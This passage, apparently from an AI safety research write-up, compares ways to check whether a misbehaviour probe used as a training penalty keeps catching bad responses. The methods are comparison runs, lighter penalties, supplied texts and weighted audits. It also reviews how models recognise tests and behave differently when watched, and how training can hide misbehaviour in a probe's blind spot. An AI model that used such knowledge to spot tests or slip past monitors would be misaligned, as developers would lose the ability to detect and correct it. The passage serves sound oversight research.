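| More audits | Misbehaviour and recall in the model's current responses | Rises as misbehaviour falls | Auditors may miss the same cases as the probe |

A comparison run can reduce the labelling needed to find bad responses. If 20% of its rollouts are bad, the developer needs to label only 320 to find 64 cases, instead of 64,000 at a rate of 0.1%. This saving will often justify the extra run. But the comparison model's misbehaviour hasn't been through the same selection. In the earlier example with a blind spot, the probe would catch 99% of the comparison model's bad rollouts but only 9% of those that remain after training with a strong penalty. The developer also has to keep the comparison model away from users, since it is meant to misbehave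 more.

Varying the penalty is closest to Feldbaum's idea, because it changes the controlling action to learn from the result. In the blind-spot example, audits under two lighter penalties would have shown recall falling from 91% to 50%, which is good reason to distrust the probe under a stronger one. The lightest penalty also leaves the most bad rollouts to study. But each lighter run allows more misbehaviour, and two or three runs may be too few to distinguish a trend from differences between random seeds.

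Developers can supply test cases as finished texts, which the model only reads, or as situations that tempt it to misbehave. They can score the same labelled texts at every checkpoint, and these texts don't become rarer as the model's behaviour improves. In the run where Wong and colleagues saw no cheating, only a separate set of cheating responses could reveal that the probe's recall had fallen. However, the model may encode misbehaviour it reads differently from misbehaviour it writes, which is also a problem with the texts used for refitting.

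An audit can find more bad responses for the same effort if the developer checks high-scoring responses more often, then weights each result to correct for this. For example, a bad response that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100. This is efficient while most bad responses still score fairly high. If training has lowered their scores to the range of good responses, the few that the audit finds will carry very large weights, and the estimate of how many bad responses there are will be unreliable.

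All four methods need trusted labels. Supplied texts need labeling only once, as long as the right label doesn't depend on what the model currently believes. The other methods need new labels for each model.

### When a model can tell a test from ordinary use

Tempting situations fail as a test if the model recognises them and changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can cause errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, which leaves the developer with no bad responses on which to test the probe. It may also behave badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no real consequences, in which case the developer measures the probe's recall on something closer to play-acting than to real misbehaviour.

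There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The study also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

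Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't seem to work. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), system prompts that described the setting as deployment failed to convince models, and the style of the user's prompt could override them. Rewriting the prompts may not be enough either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that signals of test awareness remained after rewriting.

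*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 with handcrafted tests, using three measures of test awareness. In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production, much closer than in the handcrafted tests. This is encouraging, but we can learn little from an average rate about the rare situations in which a model might misbehave.

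Supplied texts are less vulnerable, because the model can't remove a bad example by behaving well. The model may still encode artificial texts differently, which could change their scores. Including good texts that look equally artificial would help detect this. If the scores of both kinds shift by the same amount, the AUROC on those texts won't change, but the measured recall at a fixed threshold may be wrong for ordinary use.

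Comparison runs and varied penalties don't depend on special test prompts, but they measure behaviour in training. If a model can tell training from ordinary use, results from these methods, or from an audit that covers only training rollouts, may not apply after release. A random audit of responses to real users avoids this problem as long as the model can't tell which responses the auditors will check. However, the work it requires rises more steeply than for the other methods as misbehaviour becomes rare, and it finds harmful responses only after users have received them, unless auditors check the responses before they are sent.
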